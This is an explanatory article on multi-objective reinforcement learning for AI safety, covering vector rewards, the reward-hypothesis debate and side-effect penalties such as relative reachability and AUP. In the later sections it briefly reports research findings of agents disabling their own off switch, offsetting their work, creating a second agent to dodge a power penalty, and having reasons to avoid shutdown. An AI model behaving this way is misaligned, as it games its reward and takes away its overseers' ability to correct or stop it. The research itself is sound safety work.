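# Combining task reward with safety and ethical objectives in reinforcement learning

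## Rewards with several components: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several numbers at once, and its behaviour is chosen by applying a separate rule to them.

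Safety researchers became interested in rewards with several components because an agent that maximises a single number has no reason to protect anything that number leaves out. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) give the example of a mobile robot that should do its job without knocking things over or bumping into people. A designer could give the robot one reward for doing the job and another that penalises damage.

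The task reward measures progress on the job (papers also call it the primary, performance or individual reward). A safety component is a separate reward that measures harm, side effects or rule-breaking. An ethical component measures conduct that people would condemn or praise. "Alignment reward" is a common name for either of the last two.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in. A state might include the agent's position on a map and which doors are open. In each state the agent picks an action, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. After each step, a reward function returns a number.

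A policy is the agent's rule for acting. For each state it fixes which action to take, or the probability of taking each one. A single run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward over that run. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that

return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

When γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so two runs of the same policy can earn different returns. The value of a policy is its average return.

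The Q-value of an action in a given state is the average return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows a given policy afterwards. Many algorithms estimate Q-values from experience, because an agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state, without further planning.

All this works because single numbers can always be ranked. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) restate the classic result that, in discounted problems with a single numerical reward, at least one policy that uses no memory of the past and no random choices is best from every state.

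*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP, as a Markov decision process whose reward function returns a vector, a list with one number for each of two or more objectives. The states, actions and probabilities stay the same. Whatever the agent computes from rewards also becomes a list. The return is a list of totals, the value of a policy is a list of averages, and each action has one Q-value per objective.

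### Three ways to the goal

One small example is Doors, from a set of gridworlds (toy environments made of squares) that Vamplew and colleagues built to test whether agents can do a job without disturbing their surroundings. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) reused Doors and described its rules in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*.

The agent has to walk from a start square to a goal square. The direct route goes through two closed doors, and a longer corridor goes around them. The agent can step in four directions, and it can open or close a door when it stands next to one. An earlier version of the work, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), specifies that opening or closing a door takes one time step. The task reward is −1 for each step and +50 for reaching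 the goal, with no discounting. The safety component subtracts 1 point when the agent opens a door while all doors are closed, and adds the point back when all doors are closed again. Its total for an episode is therefore −1 if any door is still open at the end and 0 otherwise.

Three routes are worth comparing.

| Route | Moves | Return (task, safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through, doors left open | 6 | (44, −1) |
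| Straight through, closing both doors | 8 | (42, 0) |
| Round by the side corridor | 10 | (40, 0) |

The designers also keep a score, hidden from the agent, that represents what they really want. It equals the task return minus 10 for each door still open at the end, and the eight-move route scores highest on it.

The task returns in the table subtract one point for every move, which makes them slightly too low. After training, Smith and colleagues' agents scored 43 on the hidden measure when they closed the doors and 25 when they left both open. Those scores fit task returns of 45, 43 and 41 (45 less 20 for the two open doors is 25), which suggests that the final move, which reaches the goal, carries no penalty. Correcting for this would add one point to all three routes and leave the differences between them unchanged, so the table keeps the simpler count.

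The Q-values for Doors show the conflict at the level of a single action. Suppose the agent has shut the first door behind it and has just stepped through the second. It can head for the goal or turn and close the door. Closing the door gives one point less task return and one point more safety than heading for the goal, so the Q-values differ by exactly (−1, +1). An agent with a single reward could take the action with the highest Q-value, but that rule doesn't determine a choice here because each action is better on one component.

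### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some value vectors are still easy to compare. A value vector **V** Pareto-dominates another, **V′**, if it is at least as high on every component (*V*ᵢ ≥ *V′*ᵢ for every objective *i*) and strictly higher on at least one (*V*ᵢ > *V′*ᵢ for some *i*).

The eight-move route dominates the side corridor, since (42, 0) matches (40, 0) on safety and beats it on the task. Someone who cares only about these two components has no reason to take the side corridor. But dominance depends on what the designer chose to measure. If the safety component penalized every moment a door stood open, the side corridor would be the only route with no safety penalty, and the eight-move route would no longer dominate it.

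Neither (44, −1) nor (42, 0) dominates the other, because the first is two points better on the task and the second is one point better on safety. These two routes make up the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. The safety component depends only on whether any door is open, so an agent that closes one door and leaves the other open gains no safety reward. It takes seven moves and earns (43, −1), which is worse than leaving both open and therefore not on the front.

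(That is the front for policies without random choices. An agent that tossed a coin between the two routes would average (43, −0.5), and nothing dominates that either. Once mixtures count, the front often contains infinitely many policies, as Hayes and colleagues point out.)

The Pareto front rules out some policies but doesn't choose among the rest, because value vectors give only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of policies have no winner. The numbers 44, −1, 42 and 0 don't determine whether saving two moves is worth leaving a door open. Perhaps it is if the doors keep out a draught, but presumably not if they are fire doors. Information about what the doors are for has to come from outside the MOMDP.

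### Turning a list into a choice

The most common approach is to use a utility function, also called a scalarisation function, which turns a list of returns or values into one number to maximise. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the function applies to the totals, not to the reward at each step. A simple weighted sum gives the same result either way, but most other functions do not, and standard algorithms can fail with them because they rely on rewards adding up step by step.

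The other way is to use an ordering, which ranks the lists directly without reducing each one to a number. Together, utility functions and orderings give four families of rules.

The weighted sum multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results. This is easy to do, but there are preferences that no set of weights can express. Priority rules rank the objectives by importance. A lexicographic order compares policies on the most important objective first and uses the next only to break ties, while in a thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO), an objective stops counting once it reaches a set level. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises task reward while keeping the expected total of some cost below a limit, so any policy that breaks the limit ranks below every policy that keeps it. A curved utility function, of the kind Smith and colleagues propose, transforms each component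 before adding them, so that a large loss on one objective weighs more than an equal gain on another.

In Doors, a lexicographic order with safety first leads to the eight-move route, and so does a constraint that no door may stay open. With the weighted sum or the curved function, the route depends on the numbers the designer chooses.

The designer doesn't always have to settle the rule before training. If the utility function is known and fixed, the agent can learn the one policy that suits it; otherwise, it can learn a set of policies and leave the choice for later. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a public transport system that has to trade travel time against pollution, where the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price keeps changing. Working out a new plan every day may be too slow, so it can be better to compute in advance a set that contains a best policy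 for any price, then use each day's price to choose from it. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) work on a current version of the idea, in which a single model takes the user's preferences as an input and produces a policy on or near the Pareto front while the system is running.

### Where the idea came from

Mathematicians studied decision problems with vector rewards well before anyone applied them to learning agents. In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) trace the earliest results to work by Brown and Strauch in 1965. The 1998 paper puts such problems into a form that reinforcement learning algorithms can handle, and uses a donkey as its example.

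In an example from Gábor and colleagues (1998), a donkey stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one, a thief may take the other, and since it can't bear to lose either plate, it stays put and starves. They give the donkey a reward with two components, one for food eaten and one for plates stolen, and consider several ways to combine them. Under a constraint, the donkey could minimise thefts while eating enough to live. Under a priority rule with a threshold, it could compare plans first on food, counting only up to the amount it needs, and then on thefts. It could also maximise a weighted sum of food eaten and plates protected. The paper therefore already covers three of the four families. Gábor and colleagues also remark that Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have the same ordered structure as the priority rule, because a lower law yields to a higher one.

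The field grew in a scattered way after that. When Roijers and colleagues surveyed it in 2013, they complained that authors were tackling many different problems, often without stating their assumptions. They proposed starting from the user's utility function and deriving from it what counts as a solution. Much earlier work had taken the Pareto front as the solution, but the front can contain far more policies than the user needs. For instance, if the user's utility is known to be a weighted sum of the objectives, a smaller set of policies is enough.

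In 2018, Peter Vamplew and four co-authors extended the idea to safety and ethics in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They argued that agents built to maximise a single utility measure are hard to keep in line with human interests, and that designers should include explicit measures of safety or ethics alongside the measure of the main task. The paper was more a proposal than a demonstration. Doors and its related gridworlds followed in 2021 as an early test. At least one of the related gridworlds, *breakable bottles*, has since become a standard exercise and is included in the public software suite MO-Gymnasium. Its agent carries bottles it may drop and receives three reward values at each step.

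In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues described multi-objective agents that trade performance against safety or follow moral norms, and language models trained on separate rewards for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Most of the research they describe uses two to four objectives, and most existing algorithms are efficient only with about that many.

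## Deciding whether one reward number is enough

A designer who cares about both a task and safety can still give the agent a single reward. In Doors, that reward could be the designers' hidden score. Using a single reward is the usual practice, and some of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning have defended it.

### The case for a single reward

In 2004 Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one reward signal. In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), Sutton and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind made a different and bolder proposal, that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

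They argue that an agent in a rich environment needs many abilities to earn much reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff other squirrels about the location. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need to tell dirty utensils from clean ones and perhaps talk children into making less mess. Their evidence comes mostly from games. The program AlphaZero learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing in between. It found new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. Earlier researchers had tried to build such skills separately and struggled to combine them.

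Silver and colleagues also think the choice of reward matters less than people expect. Even an agent that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and build a corporation.

"Reward Is Enough" says little about conflicting objectives. It claims that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as cautious or risk-seeking preferences. It treats multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, and argues that a solution to the general problem will cover the special cases, while solutions to special cases usually don't generalise.

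In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley summarise the reply they wrote with several collaborators. They point out that a single reward is a vector reward with one component, so vector rewards are more general. They also recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Vamplew and colleagues worry most about the example of an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles. Silver and colleagues present it as encouraging evidence of how much a simple reward can achieve, but Vamplew and colleagues think it closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which a powerful AI whose only aim is to make paperclips does enormous harm in the process. They want the reward to include other objectives, such as safety, law and social norms, as well as pebbles.

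The two sides are partly addressing different questions. *Reward is enough* is about how an agent might become capable, and it could be right about that even if a pebble-collecting corporation would be a disaster.

Glukhov (2022) objects to the hypothesis on other grounds, arguing that reward maximisation is an incomplete account of intelligence, that the idea comes from economists' picture of a purely self-interested human, and that it overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism. A commenter under the post by Vamplew and colleagues complained that one could replace "reward" with "physics" throughout the paper and its arguments would work just as well. If so, the hypothesis is too general to help anyone design a reward.

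A designer has a narrower problem, which is whether a single reward can express the trade-off they want between the task and safety.

### A care robot that never compromises

Vamplew et al. (2018) illustrate the difficulty using a care robot that must balance a patient's compliance with treatment against the patient's autonomy. Suppose the patient refuses a dose of medicine and the robot can respond in three ways. The responses and scores here are invented for illustration.

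| Response | Compliance | Autonomy | Score with weights 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist until the patient takes it | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Accept the refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Remind the patient now and then | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.633 |

No response dominates another, and reminding looks like a sensible compromise. But a robot that maximises a weighted sum will never choose it.

Let *w* be the weight on compliance and 1 − *w* the weight on autonomy. Insisting then scores *w*, accepting scores 1 − 0.5*w*, and reminding scores 0.5 + 0.2*w*. Reminding beats insisting only if *w* is below 0.625, and it beats accepting only if *w* is above about 0.714, so no weight makes reminding the best choice. As *w* rises from 0 to 1, the robot accepts every refusal until *w* reaches 2/3 and insists every time after that. Even at 2/3, where accepting and insisting tie at 0.667, reminding scores 0.633.

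Plotting the three responses with compliance on the horizontal axis and autonomy on the vertical axis shows why. Reminding is at (0.7, 0.5), just below the straight line from insisting to accepting, which passes through (0.7, 0.6). Points with the same weighted score also lie on a straight line, and maximising the score means moving that line outwards as far as it can go while still touching a response. Changing the weights only changes the line's slope, so the line always passes reminding before it passes at least one of the other two responses.

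The convex hull of the points is the shape a rubber band would make around all of them. A weighted sum can select only options on the hull's edge. If reminding scored 0.65 on autonomy instead of 0.5, it would lie beyond the line, and some weights would select it.

Other rules can select an option in the dent. For example, if the designer requires the robot to maximize autonomy while keeping compliance at 0.7 or higher, the robot chooses to remind.

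### Tossing a coin instead

A good defense of weighted sums is to let the robot choose at random. If it accepts the refusal with probability 0.6 and insists with probability 0.4, its average compliance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 and its average autonomy is 0.6. That is the same compliance as reminding, with more autonomy. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, average compliance is 0.725 and average autonomy is 0.55, both higher than with reminding.

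The same trick works for any option in such a dent, because some mixture of the options around it has better averages. So if only averages matter, the weighted sum doesn't miss any option worth choosing.

But no patient experiences the average. If the robot tosses its coin once per patient, it overrules 40 of every 100 patients every time they refuse and never overrules the other 60. If it tosses the coin at each refusal, it overrules every patient about four times in ten, and they can't predict when. Neither is much like an occasional reminder, which many people would prefer despite its lower average score. Whether that preference is right depends on whether the designer should judge each episode or only the average, which is a separate decision.

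Maximising the weighted sum also wouldn't make a robot choose the 60:40 coin, because at a weight of 2/3, insisting, accepting and every mixture of them all score 0.667. The designer would have to impose that mixture separately.

### What a single reward can express

The care robot is one example, but several researchers have tried to establish in general which goals fit into one reward number. The answer depends on the meaning of "goals and purposes", as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes about Sutton's hypothesis.

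Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles. Each gamble is a probability distribution over histories, and a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. They then consider when a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, can reproduce those preferences. They prove that it can if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

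- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, it stays so when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble C, and the reverse also holds.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
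- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the start of both A and B multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard account of rational choice under risk. On their own they already guarantee that a single reward exists, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. (The theorem lets the discount factor vary from step to step, which standard reinforcement learning does not.)

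Constraints can violate the axioms, as Bowling and colleagues show with a two-action example. The same happens with the care robot if the designer wants as much autonomy as possible while keeping average compliance at 0.7 or above. Reminding, at (0.7, 0.5), then ranks above accepting, at (0.5, 1), because accepting breaks the limit. But if each is mixed half and half with insisting, at (1, 0), the mixture with reminding averages (0.85, 0.25) and the mixture with accepting averages (0.75, 0.5). Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with accepting ranks higher because it gives more autonomy. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

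Continuity also fails. Insisting ranks between reminding and accepting, so continuity requires some mixture of those two to be exactly as good as insisting. But even a small chance of accepting lowers average compliance below 0.7, so every such mixture breaks the limit and ranks below insisting.

One could conclude that constraints on averages are irrational, or that the axioms are too strong. The theorem doesn't settle this old disagreement. Completeness is also open to doubt, since a person may have no preference between two options without finding them equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy, virtues that may not be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that don't involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

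A failure of the fifth axiom is easier to repair. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If it cares enough about a steady total, it should choose the opposite of what it just received, so that the total is always 1. An agent that can't remember the first number can't do this, whatever Markov reward it is given. Adding the first number to the state solves the problem.

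*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and co-authors, 2021) shows that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one of them, a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in two states, regardless of which action it takes in which state. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that check whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one.

### Three theorems about safety-relevant goals

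Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at three classes of goal that matter more directly for safety.

Their first theorem covers any rule that ranks policies by their average returns on several components. A single Markov reward, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, can reproduce the rule's ranking of all policies only if a weighted sum of the components also does. A single reward therefore cannot reproduce lexicographic orders, constraints or maximising the worst-scoring component, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the constraint.

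Skalse and Abate compare this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that two gambles are equally good for a group whenever they are equally good for each member, and showed that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the reinforcement learning version, the reward components take the place of the members.

The first theorem is about ranking every policy, which is a demanding standard. A single Markov reward can always make one chosen policy the best, provided that policy is deterministic and uses no memory. In Doors, a weight above 2 on the safety component puts the eight-move route ahead of the other two. Skalse and Abate reply that training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. This seems right for safety, where the designer cares a great deal about how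 a half-trained agent fails. Still, the theorem doesn't prove that a single reward can't produce safe behaviour.

Most people would take a certain 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a concave utility function, a curve that flattens as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove in their second theorem that no Markov reward can build such a curve into the return. If two rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

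"All possible sequences" includes many that could never occur in a particular environment. Suppose the agent's choices branch like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, and it earns no more reward after reaching the end of a branch. A designer can then apply any curve. But they would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in other environments.

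The third theorem covers goals about what an agent could do rather than what it does, such as requiring that a robot always be *able* to return to its starting point. In one known building, a designer can list the rooms beyond each one-way door and penalise the robot for entering them, but that list is wrong in a different building. Skalse and Abate prove that for every goal of this type, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking in any one environment. They also prove that no ordinary reward does so in all environments unless the goal never really depended on the environment.

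Much of the research on avoiding side effects has this form. The theorem still applies when the reward is split into components, because an ordinary safety component measures only what happens. To avoid this limit, the component has to account for what the agent could have done.

These results don't quite refute *Reward is enough*, which lists risk-averse preferences among the things a single reward can represent. Silver and colleagues allow the environment, including the reward it sends, to depend on the whole history, so the reward can apply a nonlinear function to each episode's total. But no such reward can reproduce a limit on an average, because the limit violates independence and so can't be expressed by scoring individual histories.

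### Whether the agent maximises one number anyway

In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue for using several objectives. A commenter objected that if the agent computes a list of values *V* and then applies a function *S* to get one number, it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning with the objective *S*(*V*).

The commenter is right about a fixed weighted sum. Smith and colleagues answered that their agents combine the objectives when selecting an action, not when learning, and conceded that the label is partly a matter of semantics. One of them added that the objection doesn't apply to a lexicographic order, which never produces a single number.

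With a non-linear rule, the timing matters in practice. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that should maximise one objective while keeping its total on another at or above a threshold by the end of the episode. That total could pass the threshold early and later drop below it, so the final score isn't settled until the episode ends. They argue that a designer who insists on a single reward must therefore give the agent zero at every step except the last, which makes learning slow. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the best next action also depends on the totals so far, so the agent's state must include them. Combining rewards this way also commits the designer to judging each episode separately.

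Bowling and colleagues describe a history-based reward that avoids the long wait for a reward by giving the agent the change in utility after each step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the same final score. But calculating them requires a running total for every component, and a designer who already tracks those totals might as well let the agent learn from the components directly, as Vamplew and colleagues suggest.

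The commenter who raised the objection still liked multi-objective learning for two advantages that they thought no single objective could match. The first is that people can inspect the list of values. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a robot explaining that it went left because this took only a few seconds longer and halved the chance of hitting someone. A designer could log both components while training the agent on their sum, but separate values also provide a forecast for each objective before the agent acts, including for the actions it rejects.

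The other reason to keep the objectives separate is that people can change the trade-off while the agent is running. The commenter compared this to the brain, where a plan that involves eating gains points when an animal is hungry and loses them when the animal feels sick. An agent trained on a combined reward has learned only one trade-off. If laws or public attitudes change, it has to learn again from a new reward and performs badly in the meantime.

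If the desired trade-off changes, applying a new utility function to each objective's existing Q-values may not give the best behaviour, because those values assume the old policy. To adapt well, the agent has to learn policies for other trade-offs in advance, as Vamplew and colleagues recommend.

Another commenter, under the post by Vamplew and colleagues, agreed that people need to give AI systems a lot of information about human values, but asked what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting the reward into several channels. The reply was that a single reward covering everything that matters is very hard to write, that the best trade-off is hard or impossible to learn from it, and that the agent can't adapt when values change. The first claim has the least support. Vamplew and colleagues do report that in some of their side-effect experiments, tuning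 a single-objective agent to behave safely took much more time and effort than tuning a multi-objective one, but those experiments used toy problems.

Separate components also have drawbacks. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that learning with them generally takes more computation, increasingly so as objectives are added, and that the algorithms are less mature. They estimated that multi-objective work made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research at the time. Smith and colleagues add that the components need comparable numerical scales, or one will dominate the others. They also warn that more objectives can combine in exponentially more ways, which may make the agent's behaviour harder to predict, and that an agent whose objectives conflict strongly might have an incentive to modify or remove one of them.

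These drawbacks are hard to justify if the designer wants a fixed weighted sum and expects to keep it. They are easier to justify when the safety requirement is a limit or a priority, or when someone other than the designer will need to change the trade-off later.

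## Writing safety and ethics as reward components

A designer who keeps safety separate from the task still has to write the safety reward. This is easy in Doors, where only two doors can end up in the wrong state, but a household robot could also break a vase, block a fire exit or frighten a visitor. As Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, designers can usually anticipate what matters for the task, but the rest of the reward has to cover everything the agent might disturb.

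### Penalising the net change

Designers can avoid listing harms by penalising change in general. The method in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* calculates a safety reward directly from the states the agent observes, so nobody has to score its behaviour.

The method relies on a potential, a function Φ that gives every state a number. For a safety component, Φ should be highest when the surroundings are intact. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) gives the general formula for a potential-based reward:

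reward for a step = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the state before the step and *s*′ is the state after it. In Doors, γ is 1, and Φ is −1 while any door is open and 0 otherwise. On the eight-move route, the agent therefore receives −1, +1, −1 and +1 as it opens and closes the two doors, and 0 for its other moves.

With γ = 1, the total over an episode of *T* steps is

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_T−1)] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

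Every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the net change remains.

Using a potential prevents the agent from accumulating reward by repeating a cycle, because the rewards over any loop back to the same state sum to zero. If the designer instead gave +1 for closing a door and no penalty for opening it, the agent could open and close the door forever. However, a potential also gives no net penalty for harm that the agent repairs before the episode ends, such as blocking a fire exit for an hour and then clearing it.

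Discounting weakens the penalty because, with γ below 1, the total becomes γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). Naiff and Goel (2023) report the same pattern for a closely related penalty in their review *Low-impact agency*. If γ is 0.99, a door left open at the end of a 100-step episode incurs a penalty of 0.37 points instead of 1, and after 500 steps the penalty is less than 0.01. The agent could shrink the penalty by delaying the end of the episode, and in a task that never ends the penalty vanishes.

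The formula comes from reward shaping, where designers use it for almost the opposite purpose, to give the agent hints that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The best policy stays the same because shaping normally sets the potential to zero when an episode ends, so the hints add up to the same total for every policy. If a designer copied that convention into Doors, the last step would cancel the penalty for an open door.

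The result also depends on how the designer describes the state. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on the description. Naiff and Goel repeat a more extreme example, in which an AI system's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and eventually shift the planets' orbits. If impact is measured by mass moved, killing everyone would have a trivial impact by comparison. So even a general measure of change needs some information about what people value.

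### Choosing a baseline

To measure change, the designer needs a state to compare with, called the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines in gridworlds. At each step their agent received

task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

where *d* measures the difference and β sets the size of the penalty. They preferred a penalty to a ban on irreversible actions because some jobs require them. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

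The obvious baseline is the starting state. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that an agent with this baseline would resist all change, including changes by nature and other people. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a conveyor belt that carries sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only had to reach a goal square, and touching the sushi didn't shorten the trip. Without any penalty, it left the sushi alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline and either of the two more refined difference measures, it took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Doors has the same weakness, because the agent would lose a point if someone else opened a door and could earn it back by shutting the door.

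The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing throughout the episode. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so saving it counts as a side effect. With several difference measures, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

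They therefore recommend a stepwise inaction baseline, which assumes that the agent acted as it did until its latest step, then did nothing. The agent is penalized only once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing its work. On its own, this baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one with its latest action and one without, and compare them.

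Lindner and colleagues object that an agent should sometimes undo its own effects. In an example they take from later work by Krakovna and others, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as the door opens, whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards, so the agent has no incentive to close it.

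The later work proposes allowing offsetting but rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it has no reason to undo the task itself. Lindner and colleagues also doubt this proposal. A reward large enough to protect the result may also be large enough to outweigh other harms, many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being shut down.

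Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent therefore isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because a spill makes little difference compared with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that one is hard to define without knowing the task.

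### Measuring lost options

The designer also has to choose the difference measure. Skalse and Abate's theorem about goals that concern what an agent *could* do suggests that the measure should cover more than what has happened so far, as several measures do.

Krakovna and colleagues base their penalties on reachability, written *R*(*x*; *y*). It is 1 if the agent is already in state *y*, shrinks as the route from *x* to *y* gets longer, and is 0 if no route exists. The simplest penalty is 1 − *R*(current; baseline). They tested it on an agent that has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it stays permanently, or by a slightly longer route to a place from which it can still be moved. Neither choice lets the agent restore the exact original arrangement, so both receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent chose the corner with every baseline.

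Relative reachability measures how many options the agent has lost. It is the average, over all states *x*, of

max(0, *R*(baseline; *x*) − *R*(current; *x*))

A box in a corner makes many more states unreachable than a box to one side, so it incurs a larger penalty, and the agent learned to avoid the corner.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals in place of states. The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, and the agent loses points whenever an action changes how much it could earn from them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent

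*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|

where *R* is the task reward, *Q*ᵢ is the best Q-value available for auxiliary goal *i*, *n* is the number of auxiliary goals and λ sets the size of the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random. The idea is that breaking things changes the prospects for many goals at once, probably including the one the designer failed to write down.

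Relative reachability counts only lost options, whereas AUP also counts gains. Krakovna and colleagues tried both ways of counting in a gridworld where the agent could disable its own off switch. With an inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when only losses counted, but not when gains counted too. Penalising gains also discourages useful change. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in which an agent penalised for gaining power builds a second agent to hold the power instead. This avoids the penalty because the measure covers only the first agent's abilities.

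The gridworld results are a best case because Krakovna and colleagues computed the baselines with a perfect simulator and, for each world, chose the β that gave the highest score on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A designer who had that measure could use it as the reward. Exact relative reachability also compares every pair of states, or a trillion pairs for a world with a million states.

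Turner and colleagues tested AUP on a larger scale in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that the task reward ignored. With one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, the AUP agent disturbed these cells between 28% and about 75% as much as a standard agent did across four tasks. It matched or beat the standard agent's task reward on three of them.

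This is encouraging, but the method was sensitive to its settings. In a separate set of runs on one task, using eight auxiliary goals instead of one cut the average task reward from 30.9 to 0.2. This surprised Turner and colleagues because extra goals had helped in earlier, smaller worlds. When they made the penalty much larger, the agent stopped moving.

None of these measures automatically separates bad changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for output and penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the controller keeps preferring the toxic process until the penalty is high enough to shut the plant down. The designer could assign values to different effects, but the method was meant to avoid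 having to specify which effects matter.

### Rules and praiseworthy acts

When designers know which conduct they want to prevent, they can write a rule against it and subtract a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent breaks the rule. But a component made only of penalties does not reward supererogatory acts, which are good but not obligatory.

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, therefore define a moral value as a set of norms plus an evaluation function. A norm prohibits, permits or obliges an action. The evaluation function *E* rates actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The ethical reward has two parts:

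- **Normative reward:** −1 for each norm the agent breaks, whether by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory when it could.
- **Evaluative reward:** max(0, *E*), so praiseworthy acts earn their rating and all others earn 0.

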